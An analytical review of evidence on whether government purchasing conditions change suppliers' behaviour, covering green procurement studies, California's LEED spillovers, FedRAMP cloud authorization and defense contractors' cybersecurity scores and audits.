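Omri Even-Tov and colleagues used ten years of data on about 2,700 US companies to compare what the companies said about the environment with what they did, according to *The US government's $5 trillion purchasing power has made companies greener* (2024). Companies that sought government contracts said more about climate in their disclosures. They were also 5% more likely to develop patents on green technology, and they cut emissions by up to 10,000 pounds a year per county. Even-Tov concluded that the response was not just greenwashing.

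The patents support that conclusion better than the emissions figure does. The top of the range, ten thousand pounds, is only five tons. The average winner in the recycled-content study emitted more than five million tons of greenhouse gases a year, so a five-ton cut would matter only for a pollutant much more harmful than carbon dioxide.

*The Impact of Green Public Procurement on Corporate ESG Greenwashing* (2025) measured the gap between how much listed Chinese companies disclosed about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues and how well they performed on them from 2015 to 2020. The study put one rating agency's disclosure score and another's performance score on a common scale within each industry, then subtracted the second from the first. A company that discloses one standard deviation more than its industry's average and performs half a standard deviation worse gets a greenwashing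 score of 1.5.

The researchers identified green contracts by searching more than 320,000 government contracts for products, such as computers and printers, that were on official green lists. For 2019 and 2020, after the government replaced the lists, they checked by hand whether the products or suppliers held the required certificates. They matched 516 publicly listed companies to green contracts.

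Companies had lower greenwashing scores when green contracts made up more of their revenue. The estimated reduction is only about 0.1 points for a company that earns 10% of its revenue from green contracts, and about 0.26 points at the highest share in the data, about 27%. The article overstates the effect by giving the average reduction as 1.093 points, about a quarter of the highest score in the sample. That figure is the change for a one-unit rise in a variable that never exceeds 0.236.

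The design is also weaker than difference-in-differences around a first contract. It compares each company's years of higher and lower green sales, after removing changes common to all companies. If a company cleans up and therefore wins more contracts, the cleanup can look like an effect of the contracts. The researchers tried to correct for this, and the result held when they used the previous year's contracts. But they also found signs that the companies with green contracts were not a random group.

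The gap between the two scores could also shrink without any change in practice. A rating agency may rate a company higher because the government buys from it, or the company may disclose less. *The Impact of Green Public Procurement on Corporate ESG Greenwashing* repeated the analysis with a third agency's performance scores and found an effect in the same direction, so one agency's quirks are unlikely to explain the result. All the agencies could still be reacting to the same good publicity. The study found that both positive press coverage and green patent applications rose with green contracts.

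The study detected the effect only among companies that many financial analysts followed, in competitive industries, and at a mature stage of business. The link to analyst coverage fits the theory of false declarations, in which a supplier is more honest when somebody is likely to notice a lie. It also suggests that a green contract on its own does little to discourage exaggeration.

### What suppliers do differently

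These studies mostly agree that firms looked cleaner or more innovative on at least one measure after winning green contracts, or when they had more of them. The American and Dutch results both suggest that firms respond more when more money is at stake. However, none of the studies measured whether the government received what it had asked for. The American researchers knew that a contract covered a product on the EPA's list, but not how much recycled material the firm had used before or after winning.

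Looking for changes after an award also misses what firms do to become eligible. Suppose two paper mills install recycling equipment in order to bid, and one wins a contract two years later. The winner began improving before its contract, and the loser's improvement is counted in the trend among unaffected firms. The purchasing condition changed both mills, but the method may find no effect. Neither study can correct for this, because the American comparison group mixes losing bidders with firms that never bid, and the Dutch records identify only the winners. Suppliers that gave up bidding can't be distinguished in these data either.

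In a smaller but more detailed study, *How 1st‐Tier Suppliers Respond to Green Public Procurement Policies*, Cavallin Toscani and Vinelli (2026) examined 12 Italian firms in different industries that sell directly to public bodies. The most common change within the firms' own operations was stricter quality control of incoming goods. For example, a furniture maker that has promised recycled wood might start testing deliveries instead of relying on the invoice. The most common change to their supply networks was adding suppliers, many of them small and local.

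Firms' responses varied by industry, and especially by whether they were trying to meet a mandatory criterion or earn extra points. Cavallin Toscani and Vinelli argue that the strictness of the mandatory criteria shapes which pressures suppliers respond to. They draw on institutional theory, which holds that organizations act on rules, professional norms and what their peers do, as well as on profit. On this view, a strict requirement can change what a whole industry considers normal, while a lax one gives firms little reason to reorganize.

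Twelve cases can show what kinds of changes firms make, but not how common they are. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether the firms would have tightened their checks anyway. The changes are concrete, but most would not appear in patent records or a company's annual emissions. A new inspection of incoming wood may be what the buyer wanted, and it also puts pressure on sawmills that have never signed a government contract.

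## Natural experiments: whether effects spread beyond public contracts

When a government changes only its own purchases, private buyers may make the same change, carry on as before, or lose scarce supplies to the government. The most detailed evidence on these spillovers comes from buildings in California.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe and Toffel counted projects registered under LEED, the private rating system for green buildings, in 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Forty cities in the state had a green building policy by 2008, and most of these policies covered only the city's own buildings. Irvine, for example, required new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet to earn LEED certification. Seven cities also imposed rules on private developers, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

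The cities that adopted policies were larger, richer, better educated and greener than the rest, so their developers might have built more green offices anyway. To reduce this selection effect, Simcoe and Toffel grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of local enthusiasm for the environment. They compared each city that had a policy only with cities in the same group. They excluded the four biggest cities, including Los Angeles, because these had no suitable match. The remaining 26 cities with policies and 180 controls were also similar in income, education and solar installations.

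A second comparison covered 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did, along with 291 matched controls. A green-minded council might also speed up permits for green private buildings, which would raise private registrations in its own city for reasons unrelated to procurement, but it can't speed up permits in a neighboring city.

| Outcome | Cities compared with their controls | Average total by 2008 | Extra for each year of the policy |
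|---|---|---|---|
| Private LEED registrations | Cities with a policy | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Private LEED registrations | Neighboring cities | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| LEED-accredited professionals | Cities with a policy | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| LEED-accredited professionals | Neighboring cities | 7.2 | 0.7 |

After three years, a city with a policy would therefore have about six more registered private buildings than a similar city without one. Simcoe and Toffel describe the annual gain of 2.1 buildings as a 30% increase, but they compare one year's gain with an eight-year total, so the percentage understates the effect of a policy that lasts several years. City governments themselves registered about 0.56 more buildings a year, so if these estimates are right, nearly four additional private buildings were registered for each additional public one.

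The estimates depend on the matched cities being alike in every way that matters. Simcoe and Toffel therefore also used difference-in-differences, comparing each city with its own past. Private registrations still grew faster in cities with policies, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 26 such cities. The effect on neighboring cities remained significant but was tiny, at 0.05 extra registrations per city in the first year, 0.10 in the second and so on.

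The number of accredited professionals in neighboring cities was already growing unusually fast before the policies began, which raises another doubt. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that architects may have prepared while councils were still debating. The same pattern would appear if the local building trade was already adopting green practices and persuaded councils to do the same. Developers may also have expected rules for private buildings to follow, and such rules did follow when a statewide code took effect in 2009.

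Even so, this is strong evidence by the standards of the field. What Works Growth's *Rapid evidence review* found 26 usable evaluations of public procurement and rated the LEED study 4 on a five-point scale of methodological rigor. Only four others scored 4, and none scored higher.

### Why private developers followed

If a city's policy worked simply by telling developers that LEED existed, the response should have been strongest where people already wanted green buildings and only needed to hear about the label. Simcoe and Toffel found no stronger response in cities with more Priuses, more graduates or more votes for environmental ballot measures. But the Prius result was imprecise, and one alternative calculation did find a stronger response in cities with many Priuses.

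The effect on the number of accredited professionals did not shrink as cities got bigger in any of the six versions of the analysis. This counts against another possible explanation, that public orders made green materials and advice cheaper by giving suppliers more practice or attracting competitors. Those changes should matter most in small cities, where suppliers have few customers and few rivals.

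The deadlock between architects and developers can exist only if more architects lead to more green buildings and more green buildings lead to more architects. Since the two grow together, a simple correlation can't show which causes which. Simcoe and Toffel therefore used instrumental variables, a method that looks for an outside factor that influences one of the two and should affect the other only through the first.

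The study used green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away to estimate how LEED-accredited professionals affect private LEED registrations. Such a policy gives architects across the region a reason to earn the credential, and they can then work in nearer cities too. The policy should not otherwise affect a developer who builds 40 miles away. Among 244 cities without a policy of their own, doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more private registrations per city by 2008, roughly twice the estimate from the simple correlation.

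To estimate the reverse effect, they used the number of new buildings started in a city, given its population. A city with a construction boom has more chances to get a green project, whether or not its architects care about LEED. Each extra private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

Both methods could fail. A developer with projects across a region might hear about LEED from the distant city without an architect's help, and a construction boom might attract more architects of every kind, including some with LEED credentials. Simcoe and Toffel also acknowledge that a deadlock would require two positive effects, but that finding both does not prove there was one.

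Californian developers also had a financial reason to follow, because LEED buildings command rents about 3 to 5% higher. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about other markets for this reason, and because government accounts for a large share of construction and LEED was new. A supplier whose private customers will not pay for a safeguard lacks this incentive.

### What a LEED registration records

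A developer registers a project early to declare that it intends to seek certification. Registration cost about $450 to $600 at the time, and certification usually came two to three years later. Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations because many buildings were unfinished when their data ended. They had only anecdotal evidence that most registered buildings were eventually certified.

Even a certificate mainly describes a building's design. LEED gives points for features as cheap as bicycle racks and as expensive as cleaning up a polluted site, and a building can earn many points without using much less energy. The extra design work and documentation cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, so some developers may have added the label to buildings they would have made green anyway.

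Simcoe and Toffel did not measure energy use, and the earlier evidence they cite is mixed. Engineers estimated that 121 certified buildings used 25 to 30% less energy than the national average for comparable projects. But the owners volunteered the data, and those with high energy bills had less reason to take part. Other observers reported that some certified buildings saved no energy. The Californian results are therefore much better evidence that private developers adopted a standard than that they reduced pollution.

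### Organic farming in Sweden

In 2006 the Swedish government set a goal that 25% of the food bought by public bodies should be organic by 2010. It hoped the extra demand would persuade farmers to convert their land. The goal was voluntary, but many municipalities adopted goals of their own. According to What Works Growth, an analysis of 290 municipalities found that each percentage point added to a municipality's goal raised the organic share of its food spending by about 0.3 percentage points.

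*How Green Public Procurement can drive conversion of farmland* (Lindström, Lundberg and Marklund, 2020) tested whether farmers responded. It combined data on municipal food purchases from 2003 to 2016 with records of land use and of subsidies paid to organic farmers, and concluded that both the policy and the subsidies had increased organic farmland. But the result seems to depend on the statistical method. An earlier analysis of Swedish municipal purchases over the same years found that the growth was due to subsidies and could not be explained by public buying.

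Extra organic land also isn't necessarily a spillover, because some of it may only supply the public kitchens. Much of what those kitchens spend never reaches Swedish farmers, as Jörgensen (2021) explains in *Stimulating green production through the public procurement of final products*. Bananas alone made up roughly a tenth of the country's organic food sales, and buying them doesn't convert any Swedish farmland to organic. Demand for milk is much more closely linked to local land. Rising yields weaken this link for every crop, since farmers need less land to grow the same amount of food.

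In 2019 organic products accounted for an estimated 39% of public food purchases but only 7.4% of food sales in shops, according to Jörgensen. Tunberg (2021), in *The public sector can contribute to increased organic food production*, reports another finding from Lindström's doctoral thesis, that people who buy organic milk are relatively sensitive to its price. Private sales could therefore fall if public orders push the price up (crowding out), or grow if large orders bring it down.

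The European Environment Agency's *Area under organic farming* reports that the organic share of Swedish farmland more than doubled after 2006 but is now falling, partly because of inflation and a growing preference for local food. The government's higher target for public kitchens, 60% by 2030, has not prevented the decline.

### Green patents near federal contracts

Public buying might also encourage invention in the places where contractors do the work. *Public procurement, local labor markets and green technological change* (Orsatti, Perruchas and colleagues, 2017) examined this in 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. It compared total federal spending on green products and services in each zone from 2000 to 2011 with the zone's stock of green patents a year later. Frequently cited patents counted for more, and patents counted for gradually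 less as they aged.

In their preliminary draft, 1% more green procurement was associated with a 0.077% larger stock of green patents. At that rate, a zone that doubled its green procurement would have about 5% more green patents. The estimate falls slightly, to 0.063%, when the researchers compare each zone only with its own past. The link was stronger for spending on services than for spending on products, and stronger in zones with many managers, scientists and other professionals. The published version, Orsatti, Perruchas and colleagues (2020), has the same title and confirms the main result.

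This evidence of a spillover is weaker than that from California. The patents may belong to the contractors themselves, in which case nothing has spread to other firms. Agencies may also buy green services where green engineers already work. The draft controls for each zone's population density, employment, number of firms and research jobs, but not for its ordinary federal contracts, which might fund research of every kind. The published version found no sign that green procurement in one zone increased green patents in neighboring zones, whereas LEED appeared to spread across city boundaries.

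### American suppliers and Europe's 2014 reform

Studies of contract winners miss firms that improve their environmental practices in the hope of winning contracts later. Huang (2025), in *The Role of Government Contracting in Corporate Environmental Policies*, looked for such firms among American companies that had not won any green contracts. In February 2014 the European Union adopted two directives that encouraged public buyers to consider environmental and social goals. The share of contract value with green requirements then rose by about eight percentage points more among EU agencies than among American ones.

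Huang compared American firms that already held ordinary contracts with EU agencies to American firms that had never held one. Huang measured how many new steps the firms' American plants reported taking to prevent pollution at its source, such as stopping leaks or changing a production process. Plants must report these steps to the Environmental Protection Agency for each toxic chemical they handle.

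After the reform, the firms with EU contracts reported nearly 4% more new steps than the others. The two groups had not diverged before 2014, and the gap grew from about 3% that year to 4.5% from 2017 onward. The gap remained when Huang compared firms of similar size, profitability, emissions and government sales in the same industry. The result fits the participation rule, since these firms had public sales to protect and could expect future tenders to favor cleaner suppliers.

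The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentage. In the wider data, plants reported no new step in about 93% of cases, and the transformation Huang applied to the counts does not give reliable percentages when most of them are zero. The timing is also a little surprising, because EU countries had until April 2016 to write the directives into national law, yet the American plants appear to have responded in 2014. Their owners may have been preparing early, or something else may have changed for firms that sell in Europe, such as the environmental disclosure rules the EU also adopted in 2014. Huang found that pressure from corporate customers did not explain the result, but it is hard to rule out every other European influence.

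The firms' response shows a change outside the contracts the condition covered, in factories overseas from the buyers. But the firms were already government suppliers, so it does not show that private markets follow public ones. Huang also counted the steps that plants reported, not the pollution they avoided, and a plant can report a minor valve change as easily as a new production line.

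## Administrative records: what cloud authorization changed among cloud providers

Most of the evidence on FedRAMP comes from the program's own counts and from surveys by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These records show how many cloud services the government approved and how widely agencies used them, but much less about what providers changed to win approval.

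### How widely agencies used the program

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that the 24 major federal agencies held 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports 1,478 in April 2023. GAO counted each agency's authorization separately, so a service with five agency customers counts five times. Only 300 services were authorized in April 2023, or one for about every five agency authorizations. Agencies were therefore reusing each other's reviews, as the program intended.

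Growth slowed from roughly 50% a year before July 2019 to about 13% a year afterward. Neither rate is precise. The figures up to 2019 came from approval letters that agencies sent to FedRAMP voluntarily, and GAO found that FedRAMP had received the letter for the cloud service for only three of the ten systems it examined at four agencies. The counts therefore miss some use, and part of the growth could come from agencies sending in more of their letters.

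Agencies also bought outside the program. The White House budget office had required them to use FedRAMP for all cloud services by June 2014, but in GAO's first survey, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always do so. One agency was using 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 were using 157 between them. Of the 47 providers that responded, 31 also said agencies had used their services without authorization.

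Two agencies told GAO that no authorized provider could meet their needs. An official at another said that providers found compliance too expensive and would not attempt it without enough federal demand. GAO also blamed the budget office, which did not check whether agencies followed the rule. A provider that can sell to agencies without authorization has less to gain from getting it, so w in the participation rule is smaller than the official policy implies.

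At the end of 2022, nine agencies reported using unauthorized services, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. The fall from 15 agencies to nine may not be real progress, because agencies gave the earlier answers to an auditor and the later ones to the office that sets the rule. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO they had used unauthorized services, yet neither was among the nine.

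### The surge of 2025

GSA approved 49 services in fiscal year 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025) and 144 in fiscal year 2025 (FedRAMP, *Timeline*). Most of this increase came from changes in FedRAMP's office, not from new effort by suppliers.

FedRAMP began the year with nearly 90 services waiting for authorization and assigned almost all its staff to clearing the backlog (FedRAMP, 2025). By the end of July 2025, providers had submitted 69 packages for the traditional route, already more than the previous full-year record of 67 (FedRAMP, 2025). FedRAMP had granted 114 authorizations by then (GSA, 2025), so more than 40 of those services must have applied in an earlier year. Supplier interest was therefore growing, but much more slowly than authorizations.

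FedRAMP's board also relaxed the final review. Reviewers stopped trying to eliminate all risk and instead checked that agencies had enough information to judge the risk themselves. An authorization from 2025 may therefore reflect less central scrutiny than one from 2023.

GSA estimated in August 2025 that an authorization took about five weeks, down from more than a year, but FedRAMP (2025) measured this time from the day a provider submits its package. By then the provider has usually found an agency sponsor, adapted its service and been through an outside assessment. At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP put the whole process at two to three years for a new service. If the final review shrank from twelve months to one and nothing else changed, a 30-month process would still take 19 months.

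GSA linked the faster reviews to the launch of 20x. Yet 131 of the year's 144 authorizations went through the old route, so the extra staff and lighter review probably explain more of the improvement than 20x does.

The later total of authorized services fits the same explanation. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported that total in spring 2026, and FedRAMP's online Marketplace gives the latest count.

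| Date | Authorized services |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 300 |
| October 2024 | A little over 350 |
| Spring 2026 | 500 |
| November 2026 | 557, of which 37 came through 20x |

Adding the 144 authorizations from 2025 to the roughly 350 before them gives about 495 services, so the total barely rose over the following winter. A long government shutdown delayed work, and some services may have left the program, but growth would also be expected to stall once the queue had cleared. Growth picked up again in 2026 as FedRAMP opened 20x to the public. FedRAMP also planned a temporary route for services that had lost their agency sponsor, scheduled for August (FedRAMP, 2026).

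### Early results of 20x, and the priority for AI

FedRAMP received 26 submissions in the first 20x pilot and initially authorized 12. In the second, at the level closest to the old "moderate", it received 14 and initially authorized eight. It later authorized more services under both pilots. These rates are a poor guide to how ordinary suppliers will fare, because FedRAMP limited the second pilot to firms that had passed the first, AI services on a priority list, and a few kinds of tools it considered critical.

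FedRAMP's website changelog dates the criteria for prioritizing AI services to August 2025, and ChatGPT joined the priority list two weeks later. By November 2026, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government both had pilot authorizations, and Anthropic was among the companies with products going through FedRAMP 20x, nearly 100 products in all, as Will reported. Perplexity's authorization lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its search service.

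Leading AI companies are evidently willing to go through a security review to reach federal customers, at least when the government gives them priority. It is harder to establish what they had to change. The review covers how a service protects information, so a company could pass it without changing how its AI model behaves.

FedRAMP said on its blog that agencies were already using the pilot services widely, but acknowledged that it lacked the data to show this. In July 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace stopped publicly displaying how often agencies reuse each authorization, so outsiders can no longer check the claim themselves.

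### What providers did to qualify

GAO's 2024 report has some of the best detail on the work that authorization required of providers. GAO sent questionnaires to 13 providers, eight chosen at random and five because agencies used their services most. Eight of the 13 said that meeting the technical and process requirements was costly and slow. Several had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer the underlying infrastructure. Two had to change how they encrypted data to meet a federal standard for encryption software.

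Four providers said they ran certain functions twice, once for commercial customers and once in a separate environment for federal agencies. One of these functions was vulnerability management, the routine work of finding and fixing security flaws. Another provider had to write entirely new security documents because FedRAMP required its own templates.

These are real changes in practice, but 13 providers are too few to show how common they were. The providers also had a reason to emphasize the burden, since GAO was asking about costs and obstacles. And a change made for compliance does not always improve security. For example, a company may spend heavily to replace sound encryption with an equally sound version that meets the federal standard.

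Some of the work may even have held security back. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that approval for a significant change to an authorized service took four to 12 months. Commercial customers could receive an improvement long before federal agencies did. FedRAMP later described the government versions of cloud services as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones.

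Both providers and agencies had trouble with monitoring after approval. In GAO's first survey, 36 of 47 providers reported difficulty with it, and 21 of 23 agencies said it needed improvement. Providers supplied much of the information as copy-protected PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets, which agencies could not easily feed into their own security tools, so someone had to open each file and confirm that it was current. Seven years later, Edwards (2026) reported in *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* that GAO was urging the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring.

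### A test with a penalty attached

The requirement to keep a working security inbox is much simpler, and it allows a rare before-and-after comparison. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to warn providers about an emergency cybersecurity directive and found that many messages never arrived, because the providers, which had already passed a security review, had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. From January 2026 FedRAMP applied the requirement to every provider and began testing the inboxes each quarter.

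FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% of 635 services answered the first test, which took place in March during a grace period. In July, when providers could lose their authorization for not answering, 99% answered.

The threat is a likely cause, but not the only possible one. July's test was the third, so providers had already practiced. FedRAMP also sent several reminders, looked for other contacts and asked agency customers to help reach the providers that had not replied. Still, the theory of false declarations predicts a large response here. FedRAMP tests every provider, so it is almost certain to detect a failure, and reading email is a small burden compared with losing federal customers.

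In the March test, FedRAMP also asked providers about a new requirement to publish instructions for setting up each service securely. Of the providers that answered, 91% said they had already met it, barely a week after it took effect. Because that figure is self-reported, it deserves less trust than the data on whether providers replied, which FedRAMP could observe directly.

### Whether commercial customers benefited

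In California, private developers adopted the green building standard that cities had set for their own buildings. The evidence that FedRAMP had a similar effect on commercial cloud services is weak, mainly because so many providers built a separate product for government. FedRAMP says that nearly every service authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused version. It said this while promoting 20x as the remedy, so it had a reason to make the old system look bad, but GAO's interviews with providers suggest the same.

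Some providers still run separate versions of their services for government. In November 2026 the Marketplace listed 72 services as added in the previous 30 days, and a third of them had "Government", "Gov" or "Federal" in their names. Names are only a rough guide, because a company can run a separate version without labeling it. Perplexity's listing has no such label, but the company describes its federal service as running in a "certified environment".

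A separate government version may still benefit other customers. If both versions share most of their code, engineers may fix a flaw in both after an assessor finds it in one. Staff who learn stricter procedures may also use them elsewhere. But the four providers that duplicated functions seem to have already had those functions in their commercial systems, so their government versions were catching up with commercial practice.

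There is better evidence that authorization helps suppliers sell to other governments. GovRAMP, a counterpart program for state and local governments, promotes assessing a service once for many buyers. It uses the same NIST catalogue of controls as FedRAMP, and its "Ready" status counts toward Texas's cloud security program, according to the consultancy Elevate's *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*. GovRAMP is still asking for a fast track into FedRAMP, so a provider cannot yet count on moving freely between the two.

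Suppliers also advertise the connection. Thomson Reuters' *FedRAMP Certified* (2026) recommends its authorized products to state and local agencies as well as federal ones, and says the certification satisfies many other regulations. Each additional government that accepts the same compliance work increases the sales at stake (R in the participation rule) without requiring the supplier to adapt again, which could persuade more providers to comply.

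Private buyers seem to have influenced FedRAMP at least as much as FedRAMP has influenced them. The program's entry level accepts SOC 2 audits, which companies already obtain for commercial customers, so a provider that enters this way may need to change very little. If FedRAMP 20x leads more companies to offer agencies their ordinary commercial product, future safeguards could reach all their customers, but some of those companies will already have the safeguards.

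### What the counts leave out

FedRAMP acknowledges that an authorization does not measure security. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High even though the company had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data.

GAO asked agencies directly how FedRAMP had affected the security of their data in the cloud. Eleven said security had improved, ten said it had stayed the same, one said it had worsened, and two did not answer. The agency that reported a decline said it had less control over its data and less insight into it after moving to the cloud. That is a complaint about cloud computing in general, and the favorable answers may also combine the effects of FedRAMP with those of moving to the cloud. An agency that moves its files from an aging server room to a well-run data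 center may gain security whether or not the new provider is authorized.

The counts also lack a comparison group. The government had been pushing agencies toward the cloud since 2010, and private customers' demand was growing too. Authorizations would therefore have multiplied even if every provider had already met the requirements and only had to document that it did. The counts leave out firms that wanted an authorization but could not find a sponsor.

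### A study with existing records

Researchers could learn much more by comparing providers that had similar ambitions for authorization but, by chance, different outcomes. It would be better to start the comparison when providers apply than when they are authorized, since they have done most of the work by then.

Under the old system, a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA reviewed some providers itself. The board first chose which applicants to prioritize, using criteria such as how many agencies already used a service. An applicant that narrowly missed selection was probably about as secure as one that was barely selected, but it had to find an agency sponsor or give up. If the government has kept the board's evaluations, researchers could compare the two groups over time using difference-in-differences.

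They would also need a measure of security that does not depend on FedRAMP. Archived scans of the public internet often show which version of a program a server was running, and therefore how long its owner took to fix a known flaw. Suppose the average repair time on commercial sites fell from 30 days to 18 among the chosen providers, and from 30 to 24 among those that narrowly missed being chosen. The program would then have sped up repairs by six days, and commercial customers would have benefited. If the two groups' commercial sites instead improved equally while the government versions received faster repairs, the extra effort would have been limited to the government product.

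Some applicants that the board passed over later won authorization through an agency, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Researchers could correct for this by using the board's choice as an instrumental variable, the method Simcoe and Toffel used for architects. The sample would be small, so the study might detect only large effects.

Researchers could run a second test on more recent providers by checking whether each one repairs vulnerabilities faster after adopting FedRAMP's new rules for handling them, using providers that have not yet switched as the comparison group. The Marketplace has published a dated history of each service's certification since July 2026, and FedRAMP issued a notice in November on reporting providers' progress toward the new rules.

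Scans reach only systems that face the internet, so they would miss a careless administrator or an unread security log. Breach notices, which many laws require companies to file, cover some of those failures, but they are harder to interpret because a provider that improves its monitoring may discover and report more breaches than a rival that doesn't look for them.

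## Inspections: what defense contractors attested and what they had done

Inspectors have repeatedly found that defense contractors lacked safeguards they had agreed to provide. Inspectors can check practices that internet scans cannot detect, such as whether a company encrypts its laptops or reads its security logs.

The Pentagon gave contractors until December 31, 2017, to meet the requirements of NIST SP 800-171 wherever they held controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, which inspects contractors for the Pentagon, began its pilot program in June 2019, and the first official scoring method followed that November (DIBCAC 2020). Contractors did not have to report a score until late 2020, and then only for new or extended contracts. The early years therefore show what happens when a buyer sets a condition but hardly checks whether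 suppliers meet it.

### How a contractor scores itself

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Of the 110 requirements, 44 have a maximum deduction of five points, 14 of three and 51 of one. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because nobody can score a contractor without one. The maximum deductions total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

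Two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses five points if it has no two-factor login, but three if it uses it only for remote users and administrators. It loses five points if it has no encryption, but three if it uses encryption software that the government has not validated.

Suppose a machine shop loses three points on each of those two requirements. It also loses five points because it never scans its network for vulnerabilities, and one because it has never rehearsed its response to an attack. Its score is 110 − 12 = 98. That looks nearly perfect, but the shop could have serious flaws it doesn't know about.

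Before CMMC, a contractor had to file a score but did not have to reach a minimum. CMMC set a pass mark of 110. Conditional status requires at least 88 and allows almost no gaps worth more than one point, so the machine shop would fail despite its 98. In its scoring method, DoD (2020) rated confidence in self-assessed scores as "Low" because contractors generate them.

### Two audits, 19 contractors

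The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or did not involve controlled unclassified information (CUI), or because they kept the CUI on government systems. The auditors found deficiencies at the remaining nine, including weak passwords, missing two-factor login and unrepaired security flaws.

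The buyers were also at fault. Contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved CUI. In one case, classified information stayed on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible Pentagon agency acted promptly.

The second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), covered research contractors. The auditors selected 15 of 15,187 contracts and dropped five, either for similar reasons or because they had recently audited the contractor. The remaining ten contractors were a mix of universities, nonprofit institutes and companies, according to Federal News Network's *University researchers don’t do a good job of protecting military information*.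 All ten fell short on at least one safeguard.

| Weakness | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No automated controls on removable media, such as USB drives | 5 |
| Two-factor login or strong passwords not enforced | 4 |
| Inactive accounts left open | 4 |
| Security flaws not found or repaired promptly | 3 |
| Workstations not encrypted | 2 |
| Missing physical security controls | 2 |
| No monitoring of network traffic or proper virus scans | 1 |
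| No plan for responding to an attack | 1 |

The ten contractors had 22 weaknesses between them. The auditors tested only safeguards they considered critical, so the contractors could have had other gaps. But some of the findings are debatable. The Naval Sea Systems Command argued, in response to the findings on one contractor, that the standard suggests automated controls on removable media but does not require them. Even without the removable media findings, at least eight of the ten contractors had a weakness.

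The auditors chose the contractors in both samples by judgment. Had they chosen at random, finding weaknesses at all 19 contractors would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 15% of contractors were free of them. Without random selection, the true share could be higher. The auditors also didn't compare their findings with the scores contractors had declared. The 2022 audit covered contracts that predated the reporting rule, so it tested whether contractors had kept the promise they made when they accepted the security clause.

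The contractors' explanations suggest that many had misjudged the risk or put off the work. One had turned off alerts for unusual network activity because the system had few users and its administrator trusted them. The same contractor shut down its computers outside working hours to save money, which prevented weekly full virus scans. Another believed the physical security of its building made encryption unnecessary. It had also failed to install a software patch released in 2017.

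Several contractors fixed problems after the auditors pointed them out. The one with the disabled alerts turned on new alerts, scheduled daily virus scans and closed a gap in its two-factor login. Two others changed how they handled inactive accounts. The auditors checked settings before and after, so these repairs are better evidence of changed practice than a rising self-reported score. But follow-up could be slow. An undated federal list of open recommendations from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) still includes one for the Navy to verify that a contractor enforces two-factor login.

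### The requirements contractors most often missed

DIBCAC's inspections cover the standard more systematically. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the ten requirements that companies most often failed. Companies failed the requirement for validated encryption most often, followed by the one for two-factor login. The rest included repairing flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities, assessing risks, reviewing security logs and testing the response to an attack.

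Six of the ten are tasks that staff must keep repeating. A company can buy logging software once, but its staff must keep reading the logs. FedRAMP found a similar problem among cloud providers that had passed a security review but neglected their inboxes. A failure on encryption is harder to interpret, because the contractor may have no encryption or may use sound software that the government has not validated.

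Henderson and Spence did not explain how the center chose its companies. At the time, the center was also inspecting firms that wanted to become CMMC assessors, so the list may not represent ordinary contractors.

### What contractors declared

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissions an annual survey of them. MeriTalk (2026) reported the latest results, which covered 302 contractors.

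| Year | Average declared score | Extremely or very confident that their score was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The negative averages mean that many contractors openly reported scores far short of full compliance, years after the deadline. The government required the safeguards but did not reject contractors for low scores, so they had little to lose by admitting a failure and little need to lie. In terms of the participation rule, complying barely improved a contractor's chance of winning (w was small).

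Scores rose sharply as CMMC's pass mark approached. Some contractors probably installed safeguards, while others may have scored themselves more generously because a low score could now lose them a contract. The fall in confidence is compatible with both explanations, and with contractors learning how strict the standard is. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because no inspector checked the scores. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score.

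Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* surveyed a different group shortly after the Pentagon suspended the move to outside certification in July 2026. It found that 96% of respondents were confident their score would survive scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score on file and a FedRAMP-authorized platform for their data. Kiteworks sells such a platform, so its readiness test favors its own product. A contractor that keeps CUI only on its own servers may not need a FedRAMP-authorized platform.

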